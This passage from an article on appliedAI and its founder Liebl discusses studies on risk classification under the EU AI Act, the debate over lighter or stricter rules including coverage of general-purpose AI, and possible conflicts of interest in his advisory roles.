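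Independent research supports the finding that the rules were unclear. In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), experts in law and computer science classified German AI products listed by Plattform Lernende Systeme. They too could not apply some provisions with confidence, and they estimated that the Act would regulate about 30 percent of the systems. Neither sample represents the whole market. After the negotiations ended, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, still described classification as complex and said it required legal, technical and industry knowledge. Two of the three work at Siemens, one of appliedAI's first partners.

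The appliedAI Institute for Europe continued the work after the Act became law. Its *Risk Classification Database* (2024) had grown to 641 classified systems by September 2024. The institute's later study, *Risky Business Safe Bets*, is less alarming than the 2022 survey. It found that transparency duties had become the most common obligation for AI start-ups, and that the heavier burden fell on certain industries and uses. Start-ups' funding did not yet reflect the cost of compliance. This could mean that investors had not avoided high-risk start-ups as they had predicted they would, or that those start-ups had not raised extra money for compliance.

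### Lighter or stricter rules

The best argument for Liebl's position is that unclear rules burden small firms the most. A large company can pay lawyers to classify its products, while a start-up with ten employees may have to prepare for duties for high-risk systems that turn out not to apply. Investors may also stay away until the classification is clear. In Science|Business' *Sprawling AI Act may deprive European start-ups of investment*, Klein said that many investors planned to favour low-risk applications. If so, money would move away from fields such as medicine, where AI could do a lot of good. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* adds that technical standards are progressing slowly and that many countries have been late to set up enforcement authorities, so companies have to prepare for the law before they can find out exactly how to comply.

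Supporters of stricter rules can accept all of this and still reject a narrower law. Vague wording is a reason to write clearer rules, but not necessarily to regulate fewer systems. If a third of AI start-ups build products that affect people's health or jobs, a large share of AI systems may in fact be high-risk. appliedAI's studies counted the systems the law would cover but did not estimate the harm it would prevent, so they can't show that its costs exceed its benefits.

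Supporters of stricter rules also disagree about who should have to meet them. *GPAI Policy Brief* (2023), a statement by AI researchers, urged the EU not to exempt general-purpose AI (GPAI). According to the summary in Ken on Threats' *Five Considerations To Guide the Regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, companies that build products on these models can't effectively remove the models' risks. Covering general-purpose systems could help start-ups by shifting duties to the large developers that supply them. But 45 percent of the start-ups in appliedAI's survey considered their own systems general-purpose, so a broad definition would have put new duties on them too.

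### Advising on rules that affect appliedAI

Liebl advises governments on rules that affect both appliedAI's partners and its own sales. Partners that build or use AI would generally save money under lighter rules. But appliedAI sells expertise in trustworthy AI, according to its website, and complicated rules make such advice more valuable, so it is hard to predict which laws would suit him best. He also has an interest in public support for AI adoption, which the 2022 survey called for. appliedAI receives grants from Bavaria, whose government he advises through the AI Council.

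Governments have good reasons to consult people like him anyway. Officials rarely know how companies use AI, and a rule that looks clear may fail when applied to a real product, which is why appliedAI's list of doubtful cases is useful. Bavaria's digital ministry contributed a foreword to the 2023 study, so at least one government took an interest in it.

Industry experts may crowd out other views even if no one acts improperly. In 2022, 19 of the 42 experts in Liebl's GPAI working group came from industry and only two from civil society. The group's subject partly explains this, but the group also studied regulation, which affects people who neither build nor sell AI. HOLO's *AI Experts Release EU Policy Brief* (2023) quotes the brief's call for wide consultation on how to test general-purpose AI, "including with civil society, researchers and other non-industry participants".

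There is no evidence that Liebl used an advisory post to win business or weaken a rule. His affiliations are public, and both appliedAI companies are in the German lobby register. Critics can check the institute's judgments case by case because it publishes its database of the systems it has classified, but they have no comparable way to check what he says as a guest at the AI Council.
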